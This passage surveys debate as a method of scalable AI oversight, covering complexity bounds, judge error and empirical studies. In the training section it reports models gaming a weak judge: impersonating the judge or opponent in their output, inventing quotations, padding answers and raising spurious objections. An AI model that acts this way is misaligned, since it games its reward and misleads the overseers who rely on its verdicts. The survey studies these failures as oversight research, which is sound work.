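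The choice between these protocols depends on how long the argument is and whether it is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas in laws and contracts that have cost governments and companies millions. If one comma can spoil a contract, there is no stable argument that the contract is sound, but Bob can read all of it, so Alice should write out the whole check. The argument for a claim that rests on a large body of research may be too long to check in full, but it can be stable if the studies are independent. None of these protocols helps with an argument that is too long to write out and also depends on every step.

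### Why black-box judgment limits further progress

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Their bound applies to a tree of sub-claims with $d$ levels and a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ at each step, where every leaf asks the person a different question. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker that sees the whole tree and may exchange any messages with Alice. If the checker has to be right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ whatever the person's answers are, the number $m$ of questions it asks satisfies

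$$m \ge (1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

With $\rho=4$, three levels and a permitted error of 10%, this means at least 52 questions. With $\rho=50$, it means 100,000.

The proof resembles the one showing that IP = PSPACE fails for a random oracle, but it reverses the person's answers on a sensitive set of leaves that the checker rarely queries, rather than the answer for a single string.

The bound counts Bob's predictions of the person's answers as well as the judge's questions. It is therefore consistent with the debates in which the judge asks only one question, because Bob does the rest of the checking. The bound is also specific to a given tree, so Alice may be able to avoid it by finding a less sensitive argument for the same answer.

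For trees that remain sensitive, a better protocol has to use something that the black-box model leaves out. The proof of IP = PSPACE works by looking inside the black box, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough. The bound also allows Alice any strategy, however much computation it takes, so a protocol might also do better by letting Bob exploit the limits on what she can compute.

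## Budgeting the judge's reading and allowing for wrong verdicts

When Bob can find a wrong step in Alice's argument, the judge needs to read only that step and the directions to it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this reading in bits. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function $f$ is the smallest $\ell$ such that, in some debate, a judge who reads at most $\ell$ bits reaches the right verdict when both debaters play optimally. The judge can read bits from the question or the transcript, and can choose each one after seeing the previous ones. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be any length.

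### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

Suppose a circuit with $s$ gates computes $f$, and each gate turns two bits into one. Alice argues for yes.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own list ends in no, he names the last gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs.

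Numbering $s$ gates takes $\log s$ bits (logarithms here are to base 2), so

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le \log s+3$$

With a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits and the whole check takes 23. If Bob names gate 417,203, an "and" gate, and Alice gave it the value 1 with inputs 1 and 0, she loses. The proof is the same as for the debate in which Alice writes out every step.

Shallow circuits allow an alternative that resembles Hintikka's game. The debaters trace a path from the last gate down to one bit of the question, with Alice picking the next wire at each "or" gate and Bob at each "and" gate. The judge reads their choices and the final bit, so the total is one bit more than the number of layers. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, this method takes 1,001 bits, and pointing to a single gate takes far fewer.

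### Why so little reading is enough for PSPACE

The judge's program in the PSPACE theorem can be written as a circuit. After the original debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit, and Bob names a wrong one. If the circuit has $m$ gates, the new judge reads $\log m+3$ bits, which is proportional to $\log n$ because $m$ is polynomial in the length $n$ of the question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits has one possible first position, two possible second positions, four possible third positions and so on, so there are at most $2^\ell-1$ positions over all possible debates. If $\ell$ is proportional to $\log n$, that number is polynomial. The debaters can skip every round the judge would never read, because an honest debater can imagine an arbitrary reply in that round and continue from there. The resulting debate has polynomial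 length, and its judge follows a polynomial-size table of what to read next.

Nothing guarantees that a program could work out this table. The exact result is therefore about PSPACE/poly, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length piece of advice. The advice may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself:

$$\mathrm{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}$$

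The judge can't read much less. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, each bit must be among the positions the judge might read, so $\ell$ is at least $\log n$, which is 20 bits for a million-bit question. The paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" as the number needed for such questions however complex the problem is, but the theorem's guarantee is weaker. If the judge's circuit has $n^3$ gates, the theorem guarantees only that 63 bits are enough.

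### A link to circuit size that has since moved

The bound $\log s + 3$ implies that if a function needs $\log n + 6$ bits of reading, every circuit for it needs at least $8n$ gates. Proving that any function in NP needs that much reading would have been a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the best lower bounds at the time as about $5n$ for circuits without "exclusive or" gates and $3.1n$ for circuits with all two-input gates. A preprint by Mishra and Santhanam later raised the second figure to $3.5n$, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026).

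An OpenAI paper of 24 November on matrix multiplication surpassed all of these with a lower bound of $n$ times a power of $\log n$ for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all entries in a list differ. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians noticed what this meant for Boolean circuits. OpenAI's formal proof covers a different kind of network, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) provides a computer-checked translation to ordinary circuits.

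So a lower bound of $8n$ would no longer be new, but the result doesn't show that any debate requires the judge to read more. A large circuit makes one particular debate longer, but the debaters may have another that needs less reading. Suppose a list has 1,024 entries of 32 bits each, and Alice claims that two of them are equal. She names two positions, Bob names a bit where he says the entries differ, and the judge compares that bit in both. The judge reads 27 bits in total, and nobody writes out a circuit.

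### Tossing coins and reading the question

Randomness barely reduces the number of bits the judge must read. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, a judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least $\log n-3$ bits.

To see why, take two questions that differ only in bit $i$ and have opposite answers. Let the yes debater play as if the question were the one with the answer yes, and the no debater as if it were the other. The same transcript can then arise from either question, with one debater playing honestly each time. Only bit $i$ itself distinguishes the two cases. A reading plan with fewer than $\log n-3$ steps covers fewer than $n/8$ of the question's bits, even counting all its branches. For the other bits it gives both questions the same verdict, so it is wrong on at least 7/16 of all these cases. Tossing coins to choose among such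 plans doesn't improve the average. ∎

This seems to contradict the debates of Condon and colleagues, in which a judge who tosses coins reads only a constant number of bits. But in that model, as Drucker defines it in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, the limit counts only bits of the debate, and the judge can read the whole question. That is reasonable when the question is one sentence, but when it is a company's archive, reading the question takes most of the effort.

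### What the bit count leaves out

Query complexity doesn't measure the length of the transcript. In the first example, the judge reads 23 bits, but Alice writes a million. Condon and colleagues' debates are even longer because each statement repeats the earlier moves. Drucker avoids the repetition with a code designed for two-way conversations. This keeps the transcript's length within logarithmic factors of the size of the original judge's circuit.

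The count also treats all bits as equally hard to judge. Anyone can check an "and" gate, but an expert may need an afternoon to decide whether a medical study has a serious flaw, even though that answer is also one bit. A human judge would also need to know what gate 417,203 stands for, and explaining that could take far more than 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound survives when debaters have limited computing power or can't see how the judge works.

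### When people give different answers

So far, the oracle has always given the same answer to the same question. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a *stochastic* oracle, which answers yes to each question with some fixed probability, independently each time. This could represent a pool of raters who disagree. The procedure that consults the oracle is then random too, and the right answer is the one it gives at least two thirds of the time.

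Alice claims that this answer is yes. She and Bob go through the procedure one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next result is yes, given the results so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part.
3. If this sum is at most Alice's probability, the result is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks her probability is wrong.

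If Bob never stops the debate, the last result is the verdict. If he does stop it, the judge asks people the disputed question many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's figure. For example, if Alice says that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in a study on caffeine and Bob objects, the judge polls raters about that one study. The sum in step 2 is uniformly random if even one of its numbers is chosen honestly at random, so neither debater can steer the results.

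Small lies are the main difficulty. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, the procedure reports a problem if a rater objects to any of them, and in fact nobody would object. If Alice claims that each clause has a 0.1% chance of drawing an objection, the calculated chance of at least one objection rises from zero to 63%. Each of her figures is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Bob can't point to one that a modest poll would show to be wrong.

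The theorem therefore needs a *Lipschitz condition* on the procedure. If the probability of a yes to each question changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of a final yes must change by less than $K\delta$. In the example with 1,000 clauses, $K$ is about 1,000. For a majority vote over 1,001 questions, each with an 80% chance of a yes, $K$ is only about 3, because only a large shift in those chances makes the majority uncertain.

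Theorem 6.2 covers any such procedure with $T$ steps. The judge says yes with probability at least 3/5 if the right answer is yes, and at most 2/5 if it is no, provided the honest side follows the protocol. The judge asks people $O(K^2)$ questions, a number that doesn't depend on $T$. The honest debaters run in $O(K^2\,T\log T)$ time.

### Twenty million judgments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the judge's share as a constant amount of human judgment when $K$ is constant. The printed protocol makes it possible to work out that constant. With $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$, the judge collects

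$$r=192\,d^2\ln 100$$

answers to the disputed question. The protocol says only "log", but the proof requires natural logarithms.

| $K$ | Answers the judge collects after an objection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 million |
| 3 | 179 million |
| 1,000 | 20 trillion |

The number is large because the poll has to be precise. For $K=1$, the judge rules against Alice if her figure is off by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. It is also large because the proof uses a loose estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on polling error, gives the same reliability with $32\,d^2\ln 100$ answers, or about 3.3 million for $K=1$.

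At the printed value, the protocol saves human effort only if running the procedure itself would take more than about 20 million human answers. The verdict of a single debate is also only 60% reliable. Taking the majority of about 130 debates would raise this to 99%, but each debate could need up to 20 million answers. The honest debaters have to estimate probabilities even more precisely than the judge. For a procedure with a million steps, they sample about 80 million predicted answers per step.

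The theorem also has a computer-checked proof in the Lean language. Its constants differ from the printed ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean version where the two disagree. The figure of 20 million therefore applies only to the printed protocol. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof establishes correctness and measures time only by the number of questions to the oracle. Changing the constants would not remove the factor $K^2$, because detecting errors of size $1/K$ in a poll takes on the order of $K^2$ answers.

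### One wrong verdict in sixteen

Polling removes random variation but not shared mistakes. If 90% of raters hold the same misconception, the protocol will reproduce it. How much harm a mistake does depends on where in the game it occurs.

Suppose Alice claims that one of four flats meets all of a tenant's conditions. She names a flat, Bob names a condition, and the judge decides whether the flat meets it. This game tree has four branches with four leaves each:

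| Alice names | Affordable | Near work | Quiet | Allows dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Mill Lane | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| Park Row | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Station Road | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

Alice's claim is false, and Bob can refute it whichever flat she names. But if the judge wrongly believes that Station Road allows dogs, Alice can name Station Road and win against every reply. The judge is right about 15 of the 16 leaves, yet under optimal play the verdict is wrong every time. With 1,000 flats and 1,000 conditions, one error in a million leaves could have the same effect. The tree would tolerate more errors if every flat failed three conditions, because the judge would then have to make three mistakes about the same flat before Alice could force a win.

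Irving has proposed a protocol for a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge on that fraction of questions. With $\varepsilon=1/16$, Bob overrules the verdict about dogs, and Alice loses as she should. But if only one flat met all the conditions, Bob could overrule one of the verdicts on it and defeat a true claim. Alice can be sure of winning only if the judge would find at least two flats suitable.

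In a large debate, Bob couldn't list every verdict he wants to overrule. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, for each question, whether to overrule the verdict, much as in cross-examination. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too often.

The harder problem is deciding which questions $\varepsilon$ should be measured on. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer towards strange questions on which people are wrong most of the time. A reader asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could check some of the questions. Another option would be to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops being useful, then lower it a little.

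*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows that when a person questions a single AI system, additional checks similarly make false acceptance rarer but give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, the person carries out 2% of checks wrongly, and one failed check means rejection. After five checks, a false claim survives with a probability of at most 3.8% and a true one with a probability of about 90%. After eight, the figures are 0.5% and 85%.

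### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

In the theorems above, the debaters know how the judge decides, but during training they have to learn this from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues model this as a long series of debates. The Proposer and the Responder know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. They see the verdict after each debate, but nobody ever tells them the right answer. A debate counts as a mistake if the Proposer's answer is wrong, whatever the verdict.

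Learning can fail even when every verdict follows the judge's rules. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. The judge gives the right answer regardless of the Responder's reply if the Proposer uses the sound argument, but gives whatever answer the Responder gives if the Proposer uses the other. The Proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument and changes them only after losing.

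- *If the Responder always disagrees*, the Proposer loses with every combination except the right answer and the sound argument. It makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it finds them.
- *If the Responder always agrees*, the Proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. It then wins every round and never learns better.

A Responder that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to disagree, because a perfect Proposer would beat it anyway. Lechner and colleagues recommend minimising *regret* instead, which counts only the losses the Responder could have avoided.

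Even this goal doesn't guarantee learning. In a second example, one special question has an unknown answer, and the verdict reveals it regardless of what the debaters argue. The answer to every other question is no, but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments will defend it. Two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, since they learn the special answer from the first verdict on it. When the debaters are opposed, the guessing means that the Proposer can't avoid losing half the rounds in the worst case. A Proposer that also keeps guessing on the special question does no worse in the worst case, yet if that question comes up every time, half its answers are wrong. The proof shows only that the goal permits this failure, since a Proposer that remembered the first verdict would meet the same goal and learn the answer. Lechner and colleagues nevertheless describe learning by opposed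 debaters as impossible in such cases.

Misjudged rounds do more damage. Let $d$ be the most mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters can be forced to make when every verdict is correct. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every $d$ there are learning problems in which $k$ misjudged rounds force a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$.

The construction has $4d$ possible arguments. The answer is yes if one of them proves it, and no otherwise. Each debate can test two arguments, one from each debater. With $d=10$, testing all 40 takes 20 debates, and debaters who alternate between yes and no in the meantime make 10 mistakes. Suppose the judge may overlook a valid proof up to five times. The debaters then have to try every argument six times before they can rule it out, which takes 120 debates and leads to 60 mistakes if they alternate.

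In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right answer after each question, and $k$ wrong labels add only a little more than $k$ mistakes. In debate, the judge's errors can be multiplied by $d$. If a judge gets 1% of 10,000 debates wrong and $d$ is 10, the worst case is on the order of 1,000 wrong answers, or 10%. Lechner and colleagues also give a method that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average, so $kd$ is the right measure up to a constant factor. The method trains $4k$ separate learners, passes each verdict to only one of them and answers by majority vote. The $k$ bad verdicts can therefore mislead at most a quarter of the learners.

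Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But their results for cooperating pairs assume that both debaters are trying to find the right answer, and a developer who could rely on that would have much less need for a debate.

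## Testing the assumptions with programs, people and language models

Experiments can show how close real debaters and judges come to the theorem's assumptions, though they can't confirm a theorem about perfect debaters and questions of unlimited length. The hardest assumption to test is that debaters can compute more than the judge. In 2018 AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues suggested replacing the debaters' computational advantage with access to information that the judge can't see. Most later studies did this by hiding a text from the judge, so their results are weak evidence about a judge who has all the facts but can't work out what follows from them.

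### Near-perfect play before a fixed judge

Irving and colleagues tested strong play on MNIST digits, in the game where an honest program and a lying one take turns revealing pixels. The programs reveal four or six pixels in total, all of which must contain ink. The judge, a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from random pixels, sees only the revealed pixels and doesn't change during the game. Neither program can lie about a pixel, but the lying one can pick misleading pixels.

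Each program chooses its moves by tree search, trying 10,000 continuations before every move and checking what the judge would decide at the end of each. The theorem requires optimal play, and this search comes close to it. The table shows how often the right digit won, averaged over both speaking orders.

| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
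|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar that makes no commitment wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so the honest program has to rule out nine digits at once. If the liar has committed, the honest program knows which digit to attack. Suppose the image is a 3 and the lie is "1". A pixel far from the middle refutes this, but a liar free to change its claim could switch to "8". With $d$ for the false digit and $\sigma$ for the honest program's strategy, the order of the quantifiers is different:

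$$\text{with commitment: } \forall d\,\exists\sigma \qquad\qquad \text{without: } \exists\sigma\,\forall d$$

Strong play therefore accounts for part of the rise from 48.2% to 85.2%, and the commitment accounts for the rest. Without a commitment, the judge still chooses among ten digits, as it does with random pixels, and strong play adds 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15.0 with six. If accuracy had fallen below the level for random pixels, strong play would have favoured the liar, contrary to the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But no condition had a single program choosing all the pixels, so the experiment doesn't show that the opponent was necessary.

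The classifier runs in polynomial time, but it isn't the theorem's judge $H$, which requires a proof that the honest side can force a win on every question. Nobody proved this for the classifier, and the liar still won on 11.1% of images with six pixels and a commitment. Most successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this is because the rules allow the honest program to reveal only ink, when it could refute "8" by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The images also have a fixed size, so neither this experiment nor the 2026 rewinding run on MNIST can test how well debate works as questions grow.

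### People with prior beliefs

A human judge may believe a false claim before the debate starts. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge arguments by prior beliefs instead of by their logic. They built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The researchers found lying extremely difficult, but they played only informally.

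Early formal studies used reading comprehension. In 2022 Parrish and others had people debate questions about long passages in one or two turns, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate. In 2023 Michael and others compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and debate did better when the judge could not see the passage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts both studies and adds that human judges benefited substantially in Khan and others' hidden-text experiments of 2024. These results support the idea that an opponent helps bring out hidden evidence, but they don't show that debate helps with long reasoning.

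More recent studies test beliefs directly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. For example, someone who believed supersonic aircraft had never existed had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market or concerned only exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three statements of at most 100 words each, and had no secret text. The group sizes below were calculated from the published percentages.

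| Condition | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant. The result would have counted against debate if the judges had kept their false beliefs or had abandoned true ones just as often. However, the debate group started ten points below the group with one adviser and ended nine points above it, and chance could easily produce a nine-point difference between groups of this size.

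A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on two-way choices is also far from an error-free $H$. Irving and colleagues had suggested taking a majority vote among several judges. When Carro and colleagues grouped the individual verdicts and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Someone using debate could therefore set aside the less confident verdicts, but that would leave only 27.6% of all verdicts.

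The debaters in this study argued for assigned positions and were not trained against these judges. The results therefore describe ordinary persuasion and do not show what happens when a debater searches for the claims on which people are easiest to fool.

### Model judges and hidden evidence

Language models can judge thousands of debates, but a gullible model makes debate look better than it is, because almost any objection would improve the model's judgments. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, reports that the model judge in an earlier study believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time.

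*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) corrects for this by training a calibrated judge, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. The debaters, which learned by playing against themselves, argued about short stories. The judge could see only the parts of each story that they quoted. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts. A fall in accuracy as the debaters improved would have suggested that skill helps liars more than honest debaters.

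A trained judge is closer to the theorem's $H$, which somebody chooses to fit the problem. But training it requires questions with known answers. The judge in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) also learned from such questions. Irving and colleagues had warned against training the judge and debaters together to test debate, because this assumes access to the truth, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

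### Judges who can see the whole problem

Without a hidden text, the results are much more mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges the full problem and a proposed solution for 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote each solution and argued for it, and the same model also played a critic who could agree or disagree. The comparison condition had no critic. These experiments come closer to testing debaters that compute more than the judge, because the debaters have no extra facts.

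The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with one adviser. The score gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
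| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | none (−0.2) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | none (+1.4, within chance) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Both conditions failed in the two pairs with no gain. When gpt-oss-20B, as judge, reached a correct verdict with one adviser, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic present, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the debaters had said. These null results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the judge carries out the final check, but they show that debate can cause a judge to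 skip that check. Neither the judge's ability to solve the tasks alone nor how much better the critic was at checking solutions than at writing them predicted which pairs gained. With only five pairs, the proposed explanation is still a hypothesis. The two logic pairs also have by far the widest gaps in solving ability, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that gap from the effect of having a better critic.

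Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to models with no assigned beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, but the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability is neither too small nor too large, although they didn't run a test that varied only the gap. The larger models probably also knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn.

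Engels and others tested oversight in four kinds of game in 2025. Elasky and colleagues report that debate succeeded most often for a given difference in skill, but that every method did worse as the system under oversight grew stronger. If a judge were good enough for the theorem to apply, making both debaters stronger would not cause this decline.

Errors in the answer key can also distort such experiments, because a judge who correctly rejects a bad solution may be marked wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up to the work on code and logic, describes abandoning three datasets because their machine-made labels were too often wrong.

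### Finding good strategies by training

The theorem assumes optimal play, whereas a developer has to train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested such training on competition-style mathematics. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both roles, solving a problem as Alice and criticising the solution as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times without being trained itself. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

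| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weak judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic had little effect on peak accuracy but mattered more later in training. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and after 30% of the training she did this about 90% of the time. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. If it had fallen as it did without one, that would have been strong evidence against debate as a training method.

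Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers, but during training she eventually came to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a learned goal. To check whether the strategies had settled, the researchers matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of the training, and there was no clear sign of cycling, which suggests that the strategies were stable but not that they were optimal.

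Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. In a separate run, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the true answers determined his reward. When he also had to convince the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn. They also describe a related 2026 experiment by Wells and others, in which Alice's accuracy improved but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. An honest debater can therefore know the truth and still lose. This differs from the difficulty in the earlier debates between people that exposed obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater often couldn't find the flaw.

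### Adding turns and words

In theory, each additional turn probably lets debate decide harder problems. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals. For the pairs in which debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. This is less damaging to the theory than it may appear, because a programming problem has the form

$$\exists\,\text{program}\;\forall\,\text{input}:\;\text{the output is right}$$

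Alice supplies a program, and Bob supplies an input on which it fails. If the judge can check that input, a third statement adds nothing. A better test would use questions that need several alternations, such as which player wins from a given board game position.

Kenton and colleagues did find a benefit from a third statement when they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, letting Alice reply to Bob made both the verdicts and her solutions more accurate. Her solutions were nearly as accurate as in two-statement debates before the normal judge, where adding a reply had made no difference. This fits the idea that further turns can move work from the judge to the debaters. However, the arguments got worse, with Bob inventing quotations and Alice responding with accusations and text in capital letters.

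Before the researchers limited the length of Bob's statements, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, but they also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Padding can't sway the theorem's $H$, so the need for a word limit is evidence that this judge was not a suitable $H$.

Developers already use short exchanges of this kind. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Like the experiments above, this training uses a fixed number of stages. Debate can reach PSPACE only if the number of turns grows with the length of the question, and none of these experiments tested that.

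## Deciding what a worst-case, asymptotic theorem shows about a real system

No experiment can cover debates of every length or debaters of every strength. Anyone who expects debate to work on AI systems far stronger than those tested therefore relies partly on the PSPACE theorem. The argument from the theorem to oversight has five premises:

1. For every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge before whom the debater on the correct side can force a win.
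2. The questions people want to ask AI systems belong to such problems, and people decide them as the right judge would.
3. AI systems can compute the winning strategies.
4. Training leads them to play these strategies.
5. They keep playing them in use, and the remaining errors do little harm.

The conclusion is that debate can oversee strong AI systems. Only premise 1 is a theorem. Irving and colleagues never claim the rest, and they call their complexity results "analogies only". Buhl and colleagues developed a similar argument for a hypothetical AI research agent and judged in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong case of this kind.

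### Whether people judge well enough

Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that once judges are above some threshold of ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate. Premise 2 depends on whether people are above that threshold. For formal problems the threshold is low. Any problem in PSPACE can be translated into a debate about a Boolean formula, and the judge then only has to put true-or-false values into the formula and work out the result, which anyone can do with pencil, paper and enough time. Nobody has such a translation for a question about a business plan, so the judge has to be able to settle whatever small question the debate ends on.

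Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to one inference: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't switch to another lemma, because she said this one was the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and it should, because a debater could include a step that looks just as logical but uses a word in two senses, as in the debate about the iceberg.

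To show that people are above the threshold, researchers would have to search hard for false claims that people accept. They could train debaters to win with wrong answers against equally strong honest opponents, using questions whose right answers are known. If the wrong side never won in 300 debates, its true winning rate would very probably be below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce such a run only 4.9% of the time. This result would apply only to those debaters, and a stronger one might find a weakness they missed. The trend as both debaters get stronger is more informative, and the decline that Engels and others found in their games suggests that those judges were below the threshold.

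Buhl and colleagues add that results from mathematics, where people can check the answers, may not carry over to other subjects. Nobody knows how low systematic human error must be, either.

If people are below the threshold, Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to those who judge well on independent tests, changing the instructions, training the judges, or limiting debate to the kinds of question that people judge reliably. Limiting the questions would also narrow the conclusion, since people could then use debate to oversee AI systems only on those questions.

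### Questions of one length

Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the length of the question, which doesn't determine the effort needed at any particular length. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, lists this among the common criticisms of the field and gives an extreme example. An algorithm that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps counts as inefficient, while one that takes $n^{10000}$ steps counts as efficient. For a question of a million characters, the inefficient algorithm takes about one step and the efficient one takes $10^{60000}$. The efficient algorithm is faster only for questions longer than about 31 trillion characters.

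For questions of a fixed length, proving that a judge exists shows little, because the judge could be a lookup table. In a discussion of the Turing test, Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible conversation of up to $10^{20}$ bits, with the reply a certain person would give next. The table is finite, so it exists mathematically, though it would not fit in the observable universe. A similar table could hold the right answer to every 1,000-bit question, and a judge that used it would need no debaters. The theorem rules out this trivial solution by requiring one program to work for questions of every length.

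It is unclear what that requirement means for a person. Aaronson notes that people can only converse for a finite time, so a Turing test of unlimited length may not make sense. The same goes for a debate of unlimited length before a human judge. He also doubts that unaided people can solve every problem in P efficiently. They could with pencil and paper, but it is hard to justify allowing paper and forbidding a computer.

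Aaronson defends the usual definition on the grounds that polynomial-time algorithms have generally turned out to be fast in practice. But oversight protocols don't yet have the track record that ordinary algorithms do. Until they do, the best remedy is to calculate the bounds for the length at hand. The 23-bit check of a million-gate circuit still looks good when this is done, but a debate that may require 20 million human judgments does not.

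### Typical questions and the hardest ones

The focus on the worst case raises a similar doubt. SAT solvers can often handle large formulas, and a judge with ordinary software may likewise be able to answer a question from a PSPACE-complete problem without debaters.

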